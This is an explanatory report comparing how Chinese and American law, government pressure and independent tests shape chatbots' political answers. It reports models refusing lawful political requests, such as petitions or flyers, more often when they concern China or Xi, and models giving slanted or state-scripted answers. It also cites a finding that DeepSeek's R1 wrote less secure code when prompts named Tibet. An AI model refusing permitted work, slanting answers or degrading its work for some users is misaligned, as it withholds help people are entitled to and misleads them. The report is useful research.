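China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans several kinds of content, including content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The core socialist values are an official list of twelve, including democracy, freedom, equality, patriotism and harmony. The list alone would give a developer little guidance, so the bans matter more.

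The Measures don't apply to AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China. The Decoder reported that they are also milder than the first draft, which would have required a government safety review of every model.

In China, a company must file a generative AI service for the public with the regulator if it could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Companies had filed 1,245 services by October 31, 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps were registered separately because they use an already filed model. An app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

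The tests that support filing are in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it. The standard lists 31 risks, eight of them under socialist core values. Those eight include harming the "national image," but also promoting terrorism and pornography. The other 23 include discrimination, defamation and invasion of privacy, which American companies also try to prevent.

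The standard describes three tests of a model's answers:

- **Acceptable content:** The company writes at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each risk related to socialist values or discrimination. Testers check the answers to at least 1,000 of them by hand and at least 1,000 with software. At least 90% must be free of all 31 risks.
- **Required refusals:** Testers ask at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95%.
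- **Required answers:** Testers ask at least 300 questions that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5%. The questions come from a set that must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs."

A model could give banned answers to half the questions about socialist values and still meet the 90% pass rate. As few as 400 questions in a bank of 2,000 might concern those values, so 200 banned answers would leave the model at exactly 90% if it got everything else right.

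Companies also have to be careful because the government can hold them liable for illegal content even if they didn't know it was illegal. ChinaFile's *II. Service-Level Censorship* adds that officials can't publicly list some banned topics, such as the Tiananmen massacre, without defeating the purpose of the ban. A company that has to guess what is banned will probably block more than the tests require.

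The standard also helps explain why Chinese companies build censorship into the weights. The 90% test covers the model's own output, before other software changes it, so a company can't pass by putting a filter on an uncensored model. The standard also limits refusals, so a model can't refuse every question about Chinese politics and history and has to learn acceptable answers. Frank found that refusals of sensitive questions fell from 25% to zero across three generations of Qwen models, while slanted answers increased. The rules are a plausible cause, though the study didn't test this.

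The standard also covers training text. A company can't use a source if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy," and it must combine foreign text with domestic text in a reasonable proportion. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, finds it unclear how well officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard.

The Chinese standard protects users fairly well from having their chats used for training. Companies must let users opt out, and the setting should be no more than four clicks away. The United States had no such general federal rule when the standard took effect, although OpenAI and Anthropic both offered an opt-out. The Chinese rule restrains companies but not the state, which can still ask for data under its 2017 intelligence law.

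### American law and government pressure

The United States does not require chatbots to pass a political content test before the public can use them. The First Amendment would make such a test, or a requirement to uphold "core American values," very hard to impose, because it stops the government from punishing most speech or forcing people to express the government's views. Laws on defamation, copyright and child sexual abuse material still apply.

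Courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as protected expression, and an AI company's choices about its model's answers look similar. But in May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output as speech.

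The government has more freedom when it is the customer. In July 2025, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," which sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy: the models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools." A developer may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

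The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. Every seller of a language model must provide its usage policy, a summary of how the developer trained or tested the model, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. An agency can also ask for the model's hidden instructions, the results of political bias tests, and details of any training done abroad. It can ask about changes made to comply with another government's rules, presumably including changes made to pass China's tests. If a seller refuses to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract.

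The requirements include no question bank or pass rate. They aren't mandatory for national security systems or for models that agencies get under a free open-source license, and they expire in December 2027 unless the office extends them. The Department of Energy (2026) included them in its contracting guidance in May 2026.

The order itself isn't politically neutral. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion a "destructive" ideology but names no conservative equivalent. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias* reports that the order responded to concerns that AI could undermine Republican and conservative causes. The order could also affect people outside government, because a company might find it easier to adjust its main model than to build a separate one for federal agencies.

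Officials also pressure individual companies. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded explanations from four technology companies after some chatbots reportedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism. In early 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the government's measures as likely retaliation for the company's speech. The American government can try to punish an AI company for its principles, but the company can challenge the government in an independent court, which a Chinese company cannot realistically do.

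### Filters, hidden instructions and search results

A company that hosts a chatbot can check a question before it reaches the model, check the answer as it appears, and add hidden instructions to every conversation. Filters on DeepSeek's servers interrupt or overwrite its app's answers about Tiananmen or Taiwan's status, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned errors for some sensitive questions, which suggests that a filter blocked those questions before they reached the model.

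In China, companies write the filters for their AI products, but the state decides what they are for. Under the test standard, a company's keyword library should have at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each risk related to socialist values, and the company should update it every week. Companies must also warn users that they may lose access if they keep entering banned content.

American companies use filters too, mostly against dangers such as weapons and child abuse. They write their hidden instructions themselves and sometimes get them wrong. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to its instructions. Google stopped Gemini from making images of people in February 2024, after users publicized historically inaccurate ones. Neither company had acted on a government order.

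Many chatbots also search the web before they answer. The software turns the question into a search and copies text from the results into the model's input, so even a model with no slant of its own can repeat a newspaper's slant. The company chooses the search engine, and the user's language largely determines which pages the search finds. A state can influence the results by censoring websites, or by offering its news for free while independent newspapers charge readers or block AI companies. Direct evidence about this is scarce. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, raises the possibility as a question for research.

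### What happens when someone else runs or retrains R1

The table uses DeepSeek's R1 to show which of these influences a user can remove. It compares DeepSeek's own app, the same weights run on someone else's computer, and R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version.

| | DeepSeek's app | Same weights run elsewhere | R1 1776 run elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question about Tiananmen** | Refuses, or deletes its answer | Often refuses or gives an official-sounding answer | Answers |
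| **Question about Taiwan** | A filter may interrupt the answer | Gives Beijing's position | Answers without the official script |
| **DeepSeek's filter** | Active | Gone | Gone |
| **DeepSeek receives the question** | Yes | No | No |

*China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, by the campaign group Human Rights in China, describes the DeepSeek app deleting its own answers on sensitive topics. Running the model's weights outside the app prevents the deletions but doesn't remove the censorship added in post-training. When Naseh and colleagues asked DeepSeek's R1 to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it refused. When they asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, it wrote that Taiwan "has always been an inalienable part of China's sacred territory."

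One dataset contains 10,030 English questions that R1 censored and that three American models had not flagged as unsafe. R1 gave official-sounding answers to 97% of them and refused the other 3%. In both cases it skipped the written reasoning it normally produces first. It also censored nearly all of the questions when they were translated into Chinese, but only 61% in Farsi, so a user's language can change the answer even when the model's weights are the same.

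DeepSeek's V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored only 13% of the same questions. The researchers had chosen questions that R1 censored, so V3 was bound to censor fewer of them. But such a large difference suggests that much of the censorship came from R1's own post-training.

Some people who thought they had escaped DeepSeek's censorship by running it at home were using a different model. Fortune (2025) ran an eight-billion-parameter version on a laptop, and it discussed Tiananmen. That version was one of several smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. In tests by Naseh and colleagues, these models censored their answers to fewer than 1% of the 10,030 questions. The laptop version still did not answer when asked whether Xi had done anything bad, though it answered the same question about Trump.

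To make R1 1776, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them. The retrained model showed none of the censorship patterns on the 10,030 questions. Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports that it reasons as well as the original. Uncensored answers can still be wrong, however. For example, R1 1776 described the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a democracy manifesto, and the AI model that checked its answers found both claims false.

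Retraining also preserves most of the original training text's influence, along with any censorship outside the topics Perplexity chose. It adds the judgment of Perplexity, which decided what counted as an evasive answer and named the model after the year of American independence.

### Whether "American values" and "Chinese values" are single things

Americans disagree about most of the political questions a chatbot answers. Grok, Claude and ChatGPT follow different companies' principles, and the neutrality order was itself part of an American political dispute. Chinese models differ too, and Frank found that their answers to identical questions ranged from propaganda to fact. Calling the Communist Party's official position on Taiwan "Chinese values" assumes that Chinese people agree with it, and many can't safely say whether they do.

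People who still think the country matters can reply that law and ownership differ even where values don't. All companies that offer chatbots to the public in mainland China face the same political bans, so their chatbots are likely to make mistakes in the same direction. American companies can disagree with one another and with the president, so a user who distrusts one model's answer about American politics can try another. This argument is strong for political facts and criticism of the government, but much weaker for assumptions about family or religion, which come mostly from the training text and are barely addressed in either country's law.

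Ownership still matters when a model leaves China. The 2023 Measures don't cover services that the mainland public can't use, so they didn't require DeepSeek to censor the weights foreigners run on their own computers. But making a separate uncensored version would have cost money, and DeepSeek's owner and employees are still subject to Chinese law. An American company that hosts the same weights isn't, and it can retrain them, as Perplexity did, though American officials may pressure it over what its version says.

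## What tests of American and Chinese models have found

Chinese and American models answer very differently on subjects that the Chinese government censors, but they seem to differ much less in their general moral and cultural outlooks. A model that won't discuss Tiananmen may still answer questions about marriage or religion much as ChatGPT does. The language of a question can also change the answer, with American models as well as Chinese ones.

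### From raw answers to a headline number

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) with four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). They asked the models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as writing a statement about a policy or organizing a petition. They wrote four requests on each of 18 topics, 72 in all, varying whether the request supported or opposed the government and whether it involved organizing other people.

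Each request came in three versions that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. One was about China, one about a foreign democracy (with cities such as Washington and Atlanta), and one about an invented place. Two AI reviewers labeled each response as a refusal or not, and their labels closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 480 responses.

Four models answering 72 requests give 288 answers for each version. The counts below follow from the published percentages for the tests in English.

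| Refusals out of 288 | About China | About a foreign democracy | About an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese models** | 248 (86.1%) | 69 (24.0%) | 82 (28.5%) |
| **American models** | 66 (22.9%) | 0 (0%) | 1 (0.3%) |

The main result is the gap between 86.1% and 24.0%, about 62 percentage points. General caution can't explain it, because the same models got the same request with different city names. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but refused for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels. The test doesn't show why the models behave this way, although China's rules for AI services are an obvious possible explanation.

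The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organizing people, 60% of the time compared with 33% otherwise. This increase occurred even when the campaign supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors cared more about collective action than about criticism. But the models also refused 42% of requests that only criticized a government. They did not seem to be mistaking criticism for organizing, because three of the four classified such criticism correctly about 95% of the time when asked.

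The gap between requests about China and requests about a foreign country was 42 points smaller in Chinese than in English, partly because the models deflected more often in Chinese. They deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, for example by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. Counting these answers as failures to help widens the gap in Chinese, though it is still smaller than in English. A test that counts only outright refusals would therefore make the models look more helpful in Chinese than they are.

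### Refusals and errors on political questions

Chinese models can also bring China's official positions into answers about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, tested this by asking the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan, on topics from food to political opposition. Claude scored each answer from 0, when any mention of China was relevant, to 3, when the answer barely mentioned the country in question and resembled official Chinese rhetoric.

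Leaving out Taiwan, 551 of 5,760 answers scored 2 or 3, or just under 10%. Answers about cuisine, geography and most economic subjects were fine. The problem was concentrated in the ten most sensitive topics, where the share of answers scoring 2 or 3 varied enormously between models:

| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
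| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Chinese models don't all behave alike, even though their makers face the same law. They agree most about Taiwan, but the share of answers that failed still ranged from 50% for GLM-5 to 97.5% for Qwen. Qwen, which was otherwise among the least likely to change the subject, began its answer to a question about Taiwanese food by saying that Taiwan is part of China.

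CEIAS asked each question only once in each language. It used OpenRouter, where the companies that host a model may add their own instructions, so the exact percentages could easily change with another host. Still, Estonia's foreign intelligence service found something similar in its own tests. When it asked DeepSeek about the killings in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, the model gave a vague answer that included the claim that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue," according to UnderReported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*.

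*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) is the most careful study of factual errors. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. Seven of the models are from 2023 and are now outdated. Among these, Baichuan refused 60% of the questions in Chinese and ChatGLM refused 10%. Of the two models tested in 2025, DeepSeek refused about 36% and GPT-4o refused none.

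DeepSeek's answers in Chinese were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for non-Chinese models. An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. Such an error can do more harm than a refusal because the user may not notice it. The accuracy figures are less certain than the refusal figures because the scoring method agreed with human judges only 83% of the time.

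Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions about Chinese politics to check whether the Chinese models were just worse. Chinese and foreign models differed much less on these questions. Weak technology or different customers would presumably have affected those answers too, so censorship more likely explains most of the gap.

### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, is the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and announced that the DeepSeek models had echoed "four times as many" inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

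Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* covers the test, which used 190 open-ended questions. CAISI had a list of Communist Party talking points for these questions and checked how many of them each answer agreed with. The score is the average share of talking points that the answers agreed with. If a question had ten talking points and an answer agreed with one, that answer would score 10%.

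DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, while the American models scored 2% to 3% (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). For this model, "four times" is about right in Chinese, where the gap was about 10 points, but in English the ratio was closer to two and the gap was 2 or 3 points. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own computers, so filters in DeepSeek's app can't have caused the difference.

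This score measures how much a model repeats talking points, so it can miss some censorship. A model that refused to answer would presumably get a low score, although it would have told the user nothing.

CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The model agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek test, so the 26% isn't comparable with V3.1's 12%. On the expanded set, DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese.

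CAISI then seems to have stopped publishing these results. Neither its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro nor its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a censorship score. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department whether the tests would continue. He pointed out that the White House had told CAISI to study the subject in its AI plan. The best evidence on the newest models therefore comes from universities and think tanks.

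Government and private tests have produced conflicting results on whether a developer can remove the slant. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models "struggled to remove" official guidance embedded in them. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the American company CTGT found the opposite when it compared Chinese models with smaller ones distilled from them on 152 pairs of questions. CTGT makes the smaller models, so it had an interest in that result. Perplexity's retrained R1 is also evidence that developers can remove the slant, at least on topics they know to look for.

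### What American models refuse

American models are also more willing to criticize some governments than others. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board asked them to write protest flyers and poems criticizing leaders and governments. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech, such as China and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of requests about freer ones. All the requests came from Australia, where it is legal to criticize any of these governments.

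*‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) shows large differences between models that the average hides. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of the five about Xi, while Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for critical material about anyone. With only five attempts per leader, small differences could easily be due to chance, but a gap as large as Claude Sonnet 4's is hard to explain that way.

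Liu and colleagues found the same tendency in newer models. The American models they tested refused 23% of requests about China and none about Washington or Atlanta. The reason could be concern for the user's safety, since organizing a petition is riskier in Beijing than in Atlanta, or it could be training text in which criticism of these leaders is rare. When the models gave reasons, some mentioned local laws, but the Oversight Board warns that a model's account of its own behavior isn't reliable.

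The leading models rarely refuse requests about American subjects, but they may be more likely to refuse when partisan arguments are involved. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked responses to material from Wikipedia from July to September 2025. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time, GPT-5 refused 1.2%, and DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. GPT-5's refusals included articles on political discourse and political animosity, while DeepSeek's included freedom of speech and liberalism in China. The totals are similar, so comparing them alone would not show this difference in subjects.

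### How American models lean on politics and foreign policy

The best evidence on how models lean in American politics comes from asking people to judge their answers. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans compare answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Telling a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted. The study measured how the answers looked to Americans, not whether they were wrong. If most of the evidence on a question favors one party's view, an accurate answer will look biased to the other party.

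Anthropic uses a different test, which gives a model the same task from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and one against it, and checks whether the model puts equal effort into both. In November 2025 the company reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic designed the test and used its own model as the main grader, although Gemini and Grok scored higher than Claude. All five models are American, and their scores differ by as much as 31 points.

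Foreign policy tests have found models prone to escalation from both countries. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave DeepSeek more than 400 crisis scenarios and found that its preferences resembled those of other models prone to escalation. In the same group's earlier tests, Meta's Llama 3.1, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Alibaba's Qwen2 were more aggressive than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many of those models also recommended more forceful action for the United States and Britain than for China and Russia. These are 2024 models, so the individual rankings are out of date.

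American models tend to answer questions about American politics with a slant that many voters notice, while Chinese models often give the government's answer to questions about Chinese politics or decline to answer. Users can argue with a slanted answer more easily than with a refusal.

### Moral and cultural outlook

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, first posted in 2024, Maarten Buyl and colleagues at Ghent University and elsewhere looked beyond censored topics. They asked 19 models to describe nearly 4,000 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. A model then rated how positive or negative each description was. Asking for a description first avoids forcing the models to choose an opinion from a list.

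Western models tended to rate political figures associated with liberal democratic values, such as human rights, more favorably, while models from elsewhere gave less negative ratings to those who favored a strong state role in the economy. But models from the same country also differed. American models differed significantly over progressive values, and Chinese models aimed at an international audience differed from those aimed at the domestic market. The ratings also mix moral outlook with censorship, because the list of nearly 4,000 figures includes many whom Beijing praises or bans.

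Questionnaires about everyday values are a cleaner test of cultural outlook. The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, trust, family and authority. Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) put ten questions from it and a related European survey to five versions of GPT and compared the answers with those of people in 107 countries and territories. All five versions gave answers closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the newer versions were told to answer as a person from a particular country, their answers moved closer to those of people there in 71% to 81% of cases.

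Nicholas Sukiennik and colleagues (2025) used another standard questionnaire on cultural values to compare ten models with people in 20 countries. Both American and Chinese models matched Americans better than they matched Chinese people, which suggests that the Chinese models don't have a distinctly Chinese outlook. The reason may be that Chinese developers train on large amounts of English text, or on the outputs of American models.

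These comparisons mostly used models from 2024 or earlier, so I wouldn't rely on them for the exact position of any current model. But they suggest that not every Chinese model has a complete set of Chinese social values. On the existing evidence, differences in everyday values are too small or inconsistent to predict from a developer's nationality.

### The language of the question

If ChatGPT in English and DeepSeek in Chinese give different answers, the cause could be the model or the language. To isolate the effect of language, Waight and colleagues asked American models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in both languages, then checked which answer was more favorable to the Chinese government. If language made no difference, the answer in Chinese would be more favorable about half the time. It was more favorable 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5,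 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus.

An AI judge made those comparisons. Nine human raters, who weren't told which answer was which, chose GPT-3.5's Chinese-language answer as the more favorable one 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time, so Chinese-language answers aren't just more positive about everything. The percentages show how often one answer was more favorable, not by how much, so a slightly warmer adjective could count as much as a denial that China is an autocracy.

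Waight and colleagues also looked for signs that commercial models had trained on state media. When given the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. In a test covering 37 other countries, answers in a country's own language tended to be more favorable to its government where the press was less free. State media's influence on models is therefore probably not unique to China.

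These models are now old, but Messing, a co-author of the study, has repeated the main tests on current ones. Every model still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English, and the newer models completed far more of the state media phrases. Of nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favorable to China in both languages. Language and origin therefore both matter, though Pan and Xu found that origin mattered much more for outright refusals.

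Language also affects answers on matters unrelated to the state. Jackson Lu and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 that GPT gave more weight to relationships and context in Chinese, and to individuals and formal logic in English. Baidu's Ernie showed the same pattern. A Chinese speaker who switches from an American model to a Chinese one may therefore see less cultural change in the answers than one who keeps the same model and switches to English.

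### Politics and the quality of code

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that politically sensitive words in a request could make DeepSeek's R1 write less secure code. With ordinary requests, about 19% of its code had serious security flaws. When the researchers said that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to about 27%. CrowdStrike's report is the source of the claim, repeated by CEIAS, that sensitive words raise the risk by up to 50%, which is a relative increase. In the Tibet test, about eight more programs in every hundred were flawed.

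The test used about 6,000 different prompts that combined 50 coding tasks with political and neutral details. R1 also refused about 45% of requests to write software for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, although it often planned the program in its reasoning before refusing.

These results don't show that anyone designed R1 to sabotage code. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to react negatively to certain words might have accidentally affected its other work. That is plausible, but CrowdStrike sells security products, and R1 is now nearly two years old. Somebody should repeat the test on 2026 models from both countries and include words that are sensitive in American politics.

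### Problems with the tests, and better designs

Questionnaires are the weakest method. Many studies make a model choose between options such as "agree" and "strongly disagree," which few people ask of a chatbot. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that models gave different answers when they could reply freely, and that small changes in wording changed the result. In 2025 Ariba Khan and colleagues found similar instability in tests of cultural values, and found that a model's answers on some subjects poorly predicted its answers on others. A map that places DeepSeek a little to the left of Claude may therefore reflect the order of the options more than any difference between the models.

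Röttger and colleagues later built a better test called IssueBench, which has about 2.5 million writing requests on 212 political issues, phrased like requests from real users. The ten models they tested, including Alibaba's Qwen, had very similar biases. On a set of issues in American politics, all ten were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican voters. This is some of the strongest evidence that, outside censored subjects, models from the two countries have much in common.

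The small number of models is another problem. Liu and colleagues tried to show that Chinese models are especially likely to refuse political requests in general, compared with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between the two countries' models was 18 points larger for political requests. But there are only 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about 17 of them produced a difference at least that large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini made the difference disappear. Changing only the place name within the same request gives much stronger evidence, because each model is compared with itself.

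Evaluators also have interests. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted." Earlier, the US State and Commerce Departments had been checking Chinese models against Beijing's talking points, according to Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models*. Americans compiled the list of talking points, and CAISI has published no matching list of misleading US government claims. An equivalent test might cover the evidence for the 2003 invasion of Iraq or civilian deaths from drone strikes. Meta funds the Oversight Board, which tested Meta's competitors but also criticized Meta's model.

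Using AI models as judges raises a similar problem. CEIAS used Claude to mark Chinese models, and in the 37-country test Waight and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude Opus to judge answers from models made by the same companies as the judges. Human checks make such scores more believable, and skeptics can mark the answers themselves when a study publishes its questions and answers.

Even well-designed studies go out of date quickly. Most of the models in Waight and colleagues' study had been replaced by the time it came out in 2026, so Messing repeated the work. The gap between Chinese and American models on censored topics has lasted through several generations and many methods, so it is likely to hold for the next release, though a ranking of Kimi against Qwen may not.

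### Whether slanted answers change what people believe

Experiments show that a biased chatbot can influence its users. Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) had 299 Americans discuss political questions with a model that was secretly liberal, conservative or neutral. People who talked to a biased model moved toward its views, even when those views conflicted with their own party's.

A model can shift voters' views somewhat even without instructions to take a side. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered voters discuss the American presidential candidates with Claude, Llama or GPT-4. All three models favored Joe Biden, and his lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points. That is a large change for a short conversation, but the participants had agreed to talk about the election and gave their opinions right afterwards.

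Models that try to persuade people can shift their views more in some settings. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues studied nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

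These experiments mostly tested open arguments about elections and policies in democracies, but a Chinese model's typical answer on a censored subject is a refusal, an omission or a paragraph of official language. Someone in Brazil who asks about Tiananmen and gets a refusal may look it up elsewhere. An official-sounding paragraph might make the user trust the model less.

Omissions probably matter most to people who don't know that anything is missing. Pan and Xu make this point about users who turn to a model for basic background, rather than those who ask about Tiananmen to see what happens. In an earlier experiment on internet censorship that supports their point, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students at two Beijing universities free access to blocked foreign websites. Access alone had little effect, and nearly half of the students didn't use it. But when the researchers also encouraged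 students to read foreign news for a while, those students kept reading it and became more critical of the government.

This suggests that a censored model could have a lasting effect simply by never giving its users a reason to look further. To measure that effect, researchers would need a different kind of experiment, in which people use a Chinese or an American model for their ordinary questions over several months and then answer questions about what they know and believe.
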